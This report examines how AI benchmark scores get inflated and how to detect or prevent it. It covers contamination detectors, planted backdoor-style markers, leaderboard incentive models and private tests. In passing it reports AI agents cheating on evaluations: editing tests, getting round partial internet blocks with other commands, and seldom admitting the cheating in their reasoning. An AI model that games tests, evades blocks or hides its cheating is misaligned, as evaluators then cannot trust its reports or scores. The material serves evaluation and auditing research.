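Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants loopholes whose use a program can detect, so the results don't depend on anyone's judgement. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes but can't reveal ones the evaluator doesn't know about.

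### Repairing the tasks

The simplest fix is to cut off the model's internet access. CAISI's *Background* reports that when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance on the affected tests fell by about 15 per cent. But agents may test the limits of a partial block. MIRI describes some that tried to get around a block on certain GitHub actions by using other commands.

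Blocking internet access completely has drawbacks, because agents also use the internet to install software and read manuals, as human programmers do. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* settles on running coding tests fully offline, while letting agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites.

Evaluators can also restore the grading files before scoring, delete leftover files that reveal the answer, and add checks the agent can't see. Restoring the files works well against tampering. Several models in CAISI's logs edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits never helped them. In Thaman's experiments, tightening the test environment cut exploits by 88 per cent.

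CAISI also found faults in its own rules. Its instructions for CVE-Bench barred models from looking up extra details of the security flaw but did not explicitly require them to use that flaw to attack the server. They also left unclear whether models could download the software's source code, as a human researcher normally would. The new instructions allow the download and count overloading the server as failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms in the log review.

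Published logs let other people find problems the evaluator missed. The SWE-bench leaderboard hosts logs from its entries, so when users discovered that agents could read future fixes in a project's history, they could check how much this had affected the ranking. CAISI learned from other evaluators' logs that those evaluators had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online.

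## How can an outsider tell that a score was inflated?

Published logs can show what an agent did during a test, but not whether the model was trained on the questions beforehand. To check for this contamination, an outsider has to examine the training data, the probabilities the model assigns to words, or its answers. Developers of the best-known models keep their training data secret and increasingly withhold the probabilities, so outsiders often have only the answers.

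### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a question is suspicious if more than 80 per cent of its text falls within eight-word sequences that also occur in the training data.

Models tend to score higher on problems that are similar to their training data. Ganhotra cites 2024 research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared models' performance on the most and least similar problems in two older coding benchmarks and found a gap of 32 to 62.5 per cent. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since simple, popular exercises are probably both easier to solve and more common on the web.

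A match between test and training data doesn't always mean the model saw the answers. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a model can know the passages without having seen the questions. A search can also miss paraphrases and translations, because they share few exact runs of words with the original. Outsiders seldom have the training data, so they must trust the developer's own search. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, point out that bugs have made such searches fail and that some developers publish no contamination study.

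### Are the least likely words suspiciously likely?

Training a model on a text raises the probabilities it gives to that text's words. Researchers call the search for this effect membership inference. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known method, Min-K% Prob, which uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. An unseen sentence usually contains a few surprising words, such as a name or an odd number, but a memorised one shouldn't.

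Suppose a question has 20 words and the auditor takes the four (20 per cent) to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.001, 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05, the average of their natural logarithms is −5.2. If they are 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the average is −2.3, and the auditor would suspect that the model had been trained on the question.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen contaminated item higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The 2023 paper reported an AUC 7.4 per cent above the best earlier method, with better results on larger models and longer texts. But *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the method tends to flag unseen text made of common words, because such text contains no surprising words.

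Min-K% Prob performed worse in later tests. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) used 11 open models whose training data is public to test how well several detectors could separate collections of text that a model had trained on from newer ones. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.60. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the unseen collections, it caught 13.4 per cent of the seen ones.

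One question gives a weak signal, so an auditor can pool the signals from a whole benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference computes several such statistics for every question in the benchmark and for a set of questions the model hasn't seen, then tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method and two other detectors on 25 models. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases on samples from the Pile, a public training collection, where seen and unseen texts come from the same sources. But it also wrongly flagged all three versions of OLMo 2 as having trained on the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. The likely reason is that those questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used for comparison.

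Across all three detectors, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct, counting inconclusive ones as failures. One detector, CoDeC, puts another question from the same benchmark before each one and measures how often this makes the model less sure of the wording. The extra question usually makes the model more sure of text it hasn't seen, but tends to make it less sure of text it has memorised. CoDeC flagged all the Pile samples, including the parts that the models hadn't trained on.

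It therefore can't show which part of a dataset a model has seen, even though that can determine whether anyone did anything wrong. GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, includes training questions that developers are free to use. Zarzecki and colleagues found signs that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 had been trained on them, but no signs for Gemma 3. Even if that is right, only training on the test questions would be contamination.

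### Does the model prefer the published order?

Oren and colleagues designed a test with a known false-alarm rate. A benchmark is a file of questions in some order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. The auditor joins the questions into one long text, gets the probability that the model gives to it, and repeats this with the questions randomly shuffled. If *b* of *m* shuffles turn out more probable than the published order, then

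*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

Suppose the auditor tries 999 shuffles and the published order beats all but four. Then *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005, meaning that a model not trained on the file would do this well only once in 200 tests. With 99 shuffles, *p* could never fall below 0.01, however thoroughly the model had memorized the file. Oren and colleagues' faster version splits the questions into about 50 groups, compares the published order with the average shuffle in each group, and combines the results. This version can produce far smaller *p*-values with less computing.

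To see what the test could catch, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text plus ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data and missed all three that appeared once. In another experiment, it began to work at around four copies. They then checked four public models of the time and found little contamination. Apart from MMLU, which they analysed separately, the lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. If the models were clean, at least one of 28 tests would give a p-value that low about 3 per cent of the time.

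*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and got p-values below 0.001 for several models with 7 billion parameters. Some of those results could be false alarms, because the test's guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. If a file keeps related questions together, any model may assign it a higher probability than a shuffled version, even without having trained on it. Oren and colleagues had to leave out 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged models that couldn't have trained on them. The test also detects only copies that keep the original wording and order.

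### Reworded questions and reinforcement learning

Rewording defeats many of these detectors, since they look for traces of exact text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that overlap searches and Min-K% Prob become less reliable on paraphrases. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) presents evidence from Arabic that translation can hide contamination too. This can happen unintentionally, because the web is full of reworded and translated copies of popular questions.

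Reinforcement learning doesn't directly train a model to assign high probability to a given text, so it may leave little for a probability-based detector to find. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, used half the problems from two mathematics competitions and two sets of logic puzzles for this kind of training. Five existing detectors then had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59, which is close to guessing.

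Their own method asks the model to solve a problem and then solve it again in a different way. On problems it had trained on, the model tended to stay on the same path, with similar rises and falls in its uncertainty from word to word. This gave average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64 on two models, which is a real improvement but too weak to justify accusing anyone over a single question. The competition results are also rough, since each contest has only 30 problems.

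*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's layers respond to small changes in a question. It reports better detection than methods that use only outputs, but an auditor needs the model's weights to apply it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluates ten detectors and finds that later training can weaken the signals they rely on, in some cases leaving detection near chance.

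A developer determined to cheat could therefore probably pass most of these tests. They are better at catching accidents and careless cheating, so passing them is only weak evidence that a developer was honest.

### When only the answers are available

Lau and colleagues adapted CoDeC's idea to work without probabilities. They show the model the start of a document and check whether it predicts the next word correctly, with and without similar documents placed before it. On unseen text, the extra documents mostly turn wrong predictions into right ones, while on memorised text they more often do the reverse. They have either effect at only about a tenth of positions, so the method picks 16 promising ones per document, and auditing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it identified 89.3 per cent of the collections that 11 open models had trained on,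 compared with 69.8 per cent for CoDeC.

The audit did much worse on newer commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made the results unreliable. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts they had very probably seen scored close to texts from 2026. The audit relies on changes in a model's predictions, and a model that already predicts common text almost perfectly has few predictions left to change. The audit also requires users to supply the opening words of an answer, which some companies no longer allow. OpenAI's contamination probe, however, got commercial models to recite parts of a benchmark.

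### Writing the test again

An outsider can measure the inflation directly by testing the model on new questions, however the model came by the old answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 human-written problems in the style of GSM8K. If the two sets are equally hard and a model scores lower on the new one, its old score was probably too high.

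The comparison depends on the old and new problems being equally hard, so the researchers checked this in several ways. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

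The worst models scored about 8 per cent lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. For a model that gets around 80 per cent right, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the best models of the time hardly dropped. Models that gave GSM8K's questions a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some had partly memorised them. A model with an inflated score can still be reasonably good. Phi-2 fell by 6 per cent but solved over half of the new problems.

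Matching the difficulty so carefully takes a lot of work, so *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for differences in difficulty instead. It runs about 20 other models on both the original benchmark and a similar reference benchmark, and fits a curve that predicts the original score from the reference score. In one illustration, a model scores 60 per cent on the reference benchmark. Other models with that score would get about 37 per cent on the original, but this one gets 72, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

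ConStat looks for a gap between a model's performance on a benchmark and on a reference set of questions, relative to other models. In a test on 61 deliberately contaminated models, 15 of them contaminated only with reworded questions, it detected 98 per cent when the reference set was new questions of the same kind. The best earlier detector caught 71 per cent. Rewording helps a developer less against ConStat, because a model can avoid the gap only by doing well on the new questions too. ConStat also found high levels of contamination in popular models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. But if the reference is a different benchmark, legitimate practice with the original's question format can produce the same gap. And if many of the comparison models are contaminated too, ConStat underestimates the inflation.

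Some benchmarks add new questions as they are published. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each coding problem came out, so an auditor can compare a model's accuracy on problems from before and after its training data ends. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites such tests on competition problems and calls the impact of contamination on complex reasoning "particularly stark".

A lower score on newer problems isn't proof of inflation, since those problems may be harder and there are often few of them. If a model solves 70 of 100 old problems and 33 of 60 new ones, the gap is 15 points, but its standard error is about eight points. The auditor also has to know when the training data ends, and the developers of Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro haven't said. New problems also don't stay new for long, because the next web crawl may collect them.

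### Marks planted in advance

Benchmark creators can plant something in a benchmark's files that a model could know only from training on them. The simplest marker is a canary string, a long random code. If a model can complete the code, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. Failure to complete the code proves little, because the model may have trained on a copy of the questions that left it out. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in the wording of the questions.

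*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2025) borrows the idea of the dye that banks hide among banknotes. It adds an unusual phrase to some test questions and gives all of those questions the same randomly chosen answer, whether or not it is correct. A model that trains on the test file learns to give that answer whenever it sees the phrase. This is a backdoor, a technique that data poisoners also use.

A clean model can still match a mark by luck. With ten answer options, its most common response to a phrase has a 10 per cent chance of being the planted one. For *B* phrases and *K* options, the chance of matching at least *t* of them is the sum, over *i* from *t* to *B*, of

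C(*B*, *i*) · (1/*K*)^*i* · (1 − 1/*K*)^(*B* − *i*)

where C(*B*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* phrases out of *B*.

| Phrases planted (10 options) | Matches needed to accuse | Chance of accusing a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 8 | 1 | 57% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.000073% |

The benchmark's designers chose the planted answers at random, so these rates are exact and don't depend on any guess about how clean models behave. The designers still have to set the threshold sensibly, as the 57 per cent in the fourth row shows.

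In a test with eight phrases on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five contaminated models each matched seven or eight, and no clean model matched more than one. All five were small, though, and in the main experiments they trained only on the benchmark, which makes the phrases easier to learn than they would be in a huge web crawl. Cheng and colleagues don't promise to catch every contaminated model, since a model may not learn the phrases or a developer may remove them. The method also doesn't work on a benchmark that is already public.

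### How many accusations would be right?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are contaminated, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 80 contaminated models and 45 clean ones, so accusing a developer because its model was flagged would be wrong 36 per cent of the time.

The same calculation works for the rates that Lau and colleagues measured, but those rates come from large collections of text rather than benchmarks, so the last column is only a rough guide.

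| Detector | Contaminated models caught | Clean models flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 89.3% | 5% | 66% |
| CoDeC | 69.8% | 5% | 61% |
| Min-K% Prob | 13.4% | 5% | 23% |
| The example with fewer false alarms | 80% | 0.1% | 99% |

Once a detector catches most contaminated models, catching more of them barely raises the share of accusations that are right. Cutting false alarms raises it a great deal, which is why planted marks are so useful. Concealment makes accusations less reliable. If it lowered the share of contaminated models caught in the first row to 20 per cent, only 31 per cent of accusations would be right, and the developers who hid their contamination best would be the least likely to be accused.

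Checking many benchmarks also adds false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, and the errors are independent, a clean model checked on ten benchmarks has a 40 per cent chance of at least one flag. Requiring two detectors to agree would raise the share of accusations that are correct to about 97 per cent if the detectors' errors are independent. They often won't be, because an unsuitable comparison set can cause the same error in both.

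### Disclosure that others can check

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the best basis for claims about contamination, with statistical tests as supporting evidence. Benchmark authors can make those tests more reliable with almost no effort. Oren and colleagues ask them to shuffle their questions before publication and say so, which would make the order test valid. *EvalSafetyGap* asks auditors to report what kind of contamination they looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector, its false alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training data cutoff. Without these details, readers can't tell whether two audits disagree only because they could observe different things.

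In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed a norm for published scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what steps were taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a second score for that part. A buyer who sees 80 per cent on the whole benchmark and 60 per cent on the cleaner part can then ask about the gap, although the score is noisier if the clean part is small.

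Ganhotra intends the audit trail for people who rely on scores without studying them. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. An audit trail replaces a single number with specific statements that a former employee, a rival or a later audit could contradict, though a developer can still lie about its training data. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks.

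## Can the rules of a test make gaming unprofitable?

By the time an audit catches an inflated score, somebody may already have gained from it. An evaluator can also look for rules under which developers don't benefit from inflating their scores. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the evaluator commits to the rules and the developers then do whatever is best for them under those rules. You-Rank-We-Rank, the rule proposed for Arena, is meant to remove the benefit of entering extra copies of a model. Other rules deal with developers who probe a hidden test set or train only for what the test covers.

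### Guessing the answers to a hidden test

Scores can gradually reveal a test's hidden answers. On Kaggle, contestants submit a list of predicted answers and immediately see a public score. Kaggle calculates that score from part of the test data and keeps the rest for the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a contestant could raise the public score without building a model. Suppose the score covers 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and the contestant submits 1,000 lists of answers chosen by coin flip. A typical list gets about 2,000 answers right, but the luckier half average about 2,025. The contestant keeps that half and submits a final list made up of their majority answer to each question. Each kept list is, on average, right slightly more than half the time, and the vote among 500 lists combines these small advantages, so the final list is right on about 61 per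 cent of the 4,000 questions. It is still right only half the time on questions outside the public score.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what the leaderboard publishes. The leaderboard compares each submission with the team's best published score. If the improvement is larger than a set margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70, submissions that score 70.6 and 64 both get the reply "70". The contestant can't tell which was better, and so can't sort most of the coin flips into good and bad. The published score can also rise only about 100 times, however many lists the contestant submits, which limits how much the contestant can learn from it. In the version meant for real contests, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission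 and the team's previous best, so the organiser doesn't have to choose it.

With *n* test answers and *k* submissions, the error in an ordinary public score can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Under the Ladder, it grows no faster than the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can therefore multiply the ordinary score's error by ten, but it raises the Ladder's limit by about a quarter. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 answers, the coin-flip attack badly inflated the ordinary score but moved the Ladder's score no further than chance would.

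Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo contest with the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. So the Ladder did honest contestants little harm, but the contest couldn't show how much it helps, because hardly anyone had fitted their model to the public score. They suggest this might be common because a contestant who only checks whether the latest version clearly beats the last one is already using the score as the Ladder would.

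The simplest way to apply the Ladder assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Halving the guaranteed error also takes about eight times as much test data. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces this to between five and six times by adding randomness to the rule.

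The Ladder protects the answers to particular test questions, but it doesn't stop a developer from raising a model's score by training it on thousands of similar questions, because the model then scores higher on the hidden questions as well as the public ones.

### Why the overtaking never stops

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this kind of training as a contest in which developers spend to raise their rank. Each developer has a model of fixed ability and decides how much to spend on test-specific training. The developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus that spending.

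Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 78 without any such training. First place is worth $10 million more than second, each additional point costs $1 million, and ties go to A.

| A spends | B spends | Leader | What one of them would rather do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, 80 to 78 | B takes the lead for just over $2 million |
| 0 | Just over $2 million | B | A retakes it for a tiny sum |
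| $8 million | Just under $10 million | A, by a hair | B can't lead for less than the prize, so it spends nothing |
| $8 million | 0 | A, 88 to 78 | A also spends nothing, and still leads |

After the last row, the two companies are back where they started. They can't recover money they have already spent, so the rows are better read as budgets they might plan. Whichever pair of budgets they choose, at least one company would have done better with a different budget, so no pair is a Nash equilibrium. The two developers in the report's opening example did reach an equilibrium, but they could choose only between two ways of dividing their effort, while the companies here can always spend a little more.

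Chen and colleagues prove that, for any number of developers, no equilibrium exists if a developer anywhere on the leaderboard can overtake the next model up for less than the extra reward for its rank. The proof covers only cases where each developer chooses a definite budget, so an equilibrium may still exist in which developers choose their budgets at random.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if the contest has an equilibrium, nobody does any test-specific training and the ranking is correct. The danger is therefore an endless race, in which the leader may just be whoever trained last, rather than a stable but incorrect ranking. They expect the race to be worst where scores are bunched together, either because models have nearly solved the benchmark or because they can hardly do any of it. Rewards that fall gradually from one rank to the next would make the race less intense, but the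 evaluator doesn't set the rewards.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Under tune-before-test, the evaluator trains every submitted model on the same test-specific data before scoring it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this to correct comparisons between existing models. Chen and colleagues ask what developers would do if they knew in advance that the evaluator would use this method.

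The answer depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a model's score after *e* training steps is *a* + *b* · ln(1 + *e*), where *a* is higher for the better model and *b* is the same for both. If the weaker model could catch up in *x* steps when nobody else trains, it needs (1 + *T*) · *x* steps of its own after the evaluator has trained both models for *T* steps. For example, a gap that took 18 steps to close takes about 54,000 after the evaluator has trained both models for 3,000 steps, so the developer needs about 3,000 times as much training to win the same prize.

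In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which word a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for ability and fitted a curve to each model's progress. Without common preparation, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would have changed the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps, or about three million examples. That is well above 54,000, probably because the larger models also gained more from the same training. The 384,668 figure comes from extending the fitted curves beyond the training that was actually run, so only its rough size means much.

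The evaluator needs only enough preparation to make overtaking unprofitable, which may be very little. For one pair of models, with a reward worth 1,000 training steps, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps would be enough. That estimate leaves out constant factors and starts from a gap of 13.7 steps, which is inconsistent with the minimum of 18 they give elsewhere.

The theorem requires the more able model to score higher after equal training. Further training must bring diminishing gains, up to a ceiling, and the extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one must not shrink as the target score rises. The Qwen curves fit these conditions, but they come from a single family of models. The theorem also leaves out chance, which could matter a good deal because preparation pushes models towards their ceilings, and if those are close together, luck may decide the ranking.

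A developer might also get around the rule by training a model specifically to respond well to the evaluator's preparation. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it treats the developer's training and the evaluator's as interchangeable.

### One ability, and permission to train the model

Chen and colleagues describe each model's ability by a single number. The best evidence for doing so comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tried the same procedure, which they call train-before-test, on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76 per cent of model pairs on average. After equal preparation, they agreed on 88 per cent, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor then accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores.

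The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks were mostly multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which the training behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The results don't show that one number would describe agents working for hours on a coding project. The theorem doesn't require a single number, since it allows each benchmark to weight several abilities in its own way, but the ranking is then correct only for that benchmark.

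A bigger obstacle is that the evaluator needs access to a model's parameters in order to change them and prepare the model. Zhang and colleagues had this access because anyone can download all 61 models. Most companies that sell access to a model through their own servers keep its parameters secret. Such a company could prepare the model itself, but the evaluator would have to trust it to make only the agreed changes.

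The evaluator also needs suitable training data. Wang and Heckel note that the mathematics competition AIME has no official training set, and that MMLU's consists largely of reading comprehension although the test covers general knowledge. When they trained a small model on 1,000 examples from one of four sources, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the source. Their own method needs only one solved example, and the choice of example changed the result by less than 1 per cent. The method still requires permission to train the model.

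### Testing at random

Equal preparation doesn't help with abilities that are missing from the test, since developers still gain nothing by improving them. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Evaluation* that better scoring can't fix this. If an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves something out, then under any scoring formula there are situations in which the model that is best for the developer is worse for society than another it could have built.

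Under one proposal, the evaluator keeps its tasks private and draws one at random. A developer that doesn't know which task will be drawn does best by training for the mix of tasks it expects. If that mix matches what society needs, the model that maximises the expected score is also the most useful one. This works even for abilities the evaluator cannot test, as long as the developer thinks they might come up, so the evaluator benefits when the developer overestimates what it can test.

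If the developer's expectations are slightly wrong, the loss is at most 4*B* · *d*, where *B* is the range of possible scores on a task and *d* is how far the expected mix of tasks is from the needed one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose society needs 50 per cent coding, 30 per cent explaining and 20 per cent safety, and the developer expects 60, 30 and 10. Then a tenth of the weight is in the wrong place, so *d* is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*. The guarantee is loose, because no model can fall short by more than *B* and so the bound adds no information once *d* reaches 0.25.

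Truong and colleagues also built a simulation from real MMLU-Pro results, with eight skills, of which the evaluator could test four. When the evaluator published its tasks, the simulated developer's model stayed well short of the best possible, no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. When the tasks were random and private, the model came close to the best possible, as long as the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own to train on.

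The weakness of a private test is that its effect depends on what the developer believes is in it, which nobody can observe. A company that suspects the private collection is mostly coding problems will train for coding, and if it is right, secrecy achieves very little.

### What each round gives away

Developers also learn from experience. Suppose a developer starts with the right expectations, but the evaluator's collection leans towards certain tasks, and each round reveals some of them. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most

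4*B* · *m* / (*m* + *F*)

where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far, counting repeats, and *F* is the number of all tasks that matter. The fraction is the weight the developer gives to what it has seen. With *F* = 1,000 and ten tasks a round, it is 9 per cent after ten rounds and 50 per cent after a hundred. The guarantee is gone well before that, because 4*B* · *m*/(*m* + *F*) passes *B* once the evaluator has revealed a third of *F*, which happens in round 34.

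Revealing fewer tasks slows this down but makes the scores noisier. The table assumes pass-or-fail tasks and a model that passes about half of them.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of one round's score | *m*/(*m* + *F*) after 10 rounds | Round in which the guarantee runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 1% | 334 |
| 10 | 16 points | 9% | 34 |
| 50 | 7 points | 33% | 7 |
| 100 | 5 points | 50% | 4 |

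Averaging over rounds doesn't avoid this problem. Ten rounds of ten tasks reduce the standard error for an unchanged model to five points, but by then the evaluator has revealed 100 tasks, as many as in a single large round. Comparing two models on the same tasks helps somewhat, because some of the noise cancels out if both tend to fail the same ones.

The formula also assumes that the developer learns slowly, giving its initial expectations the same weight as 1,000 observations. If they had the weight of only 100, the fraction would reach 50 per cent after ten rounds instead of a hundred.

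### Renewing the test

An evaluator can replace its questions regularly, as LiveBench does every month, to protect against memorised answers. But if the new questions keep coming from the same sources in the same proportions, developers still learn what kind of question to expect. Truong and colleagues argue that the mix also has to change, and that the evaluator should use incident reports, user complaints and reviews of its own coverage to find what it has neglected.

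Suppose the evaluator redirects a tenth of its testing each round towards such gaps. Anything developers learned more than about ten rounds ago is then out of date, so with ten tasks a round they never have more than about 100 useful observations. The fraction levels off at around 9 per cent instead of climbing past 50 per cent. In the MMLU-Pro simulation, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds when the evaluator corrected nothing, but peaked and then fell when it corrected 10 or 20 per cent a round.

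Truong and colleagues also derive the number of tasks per round that minimises the sum of the score's variance and the loss from leakage. For 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks and a 10 per cent correction rate, their formula gives about five. Five tasks leave a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large for ranking similar models. The formula treats a variance of 0.01 as no worse than a loss of 0.01 in usefulness, but anyone publishing a leaderboard would want far more precision.

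Few evaluators could keep up that pace anyway. HELM, Stanford University's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Truong and colleagues found the worst results where the evaluator reveals a lot and rarely updates, and they note that many benchmarks work this way by default.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a private benchmark's questions for errors. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them, and similar faults in a private benchmark could go unnoticed for years. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues add that a company that runs a private test and also sells services to developers might shape the test to suit its clients without anyone outside knowing.

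Testing a model can also expose private questions to its developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the full text of every question there, and the developer can keep a copy. In the leakage formula, *m* should therefore count every task sent to the developer, not only the ones the evaluator publishes.

A hidden test may also measure something slightly different from the public one it replaces. Dave and colleagues explored this by simulating the evaluation market. Language models acted as the strategy teams of six developers, dividing their budgets over 40 monthly rounds, while 51 groups of customers chose among the developers. Making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap between score and customer satisfaction on ten of them but widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

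The clinical benchmark, for example, mostly rewards knowledge, but the simulated developers had become better at reasoning. Suppose a model has 40 points of knowledge and 60 of reasoning. It scores 47 on the public test, which weights them 65 to 35. If the hidden version weights them equally, the model scores 50, although its customers are no more satisfied with it.

Dave and colleagues built that shift in weights into the simulation, so the simulation can't show that real private tests have one. When they gave the hidden tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. With a different set of opening benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in runs where developers followed fixed rules. In such runs, over 90 per cent of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and hardly any from developers investing differently.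 The result is a good warning about how evaluators put hidden tests together, but it provides little evidence on whether secrecy improves developers' incentives. Dave and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards.

### Private questions, public design

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* recommends keeping a test's questions, answers and marking rules private, but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The paper compares several existing tests on both points.

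| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Private | Public, with studies of how well scores predict university grades |
| US government's face recognition test (NIST) | Private, often even afterwards | Published protocols, few details of the tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Private | Broad categories only |
| Arena | Visitors write new questions | Ranking method public |
| HELM | Public | Public |

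A published design would help with the problem in Dave and colleagues' simulation, since outsiders could ask for evidence that a clinical test depends on clinical knowledge. It wouldn't expose faulty marking rules, which accounted for many of the faults auditors found in SWE-bench. To catch those, the evaluator could let outside reviewers read the test's content in confidence, or publish questions after retiring them. But publishing retired questions shows developers what the evaluator tends to ask, which adds to *m*.

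The recommendation also conflicts with *Strategic Evaluation*, although the two papers share several authors. Random testing broadens a developer's training only if the developer can't tell which abilities the evaluator can test, and a full description of the design would reveal them. An evaluator could publish how it chooses tasks without listing the kinds of tasks it has, but a vaguer description would leave less for anyone to check.

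### Proving what was run

Cryptography can let outsiders check some things about a private test without reading it. Before testing starts, the evaluator publishes a hash of the questions, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so if the evaluator later releases the questions, anyone can confirm that they are the original ones. A developer can also publish a hash of a model's parameters. If the developer of Llama 4 had done this for the version on Arena, people who downloaded the model could have seen that theirs was different.

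A hash doesn't prove that a particular model produced the answers. Some processors can provide that proof by running a program in a sealed area of memory and signing a statement of exactly which program and files they loaded. The developer could put its model into the sealed area and the evaluator its questions. Neither would see what the other had supplied, so developers couldn't collect the questions. In principle, the evaluator could also run tune-before-test on a closed model there.

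Both sides have to trust the maker of the chip, and researchers have broken such protections before. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust. They prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model, but for large models this takes far more computing than producing the answer did. Either method establishes only which model answered which questions, so a developer who had trained the model on those questions beforehand would still receive a valid certificate for an inflated score.

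## When does a company gain from a low score or a weak test?

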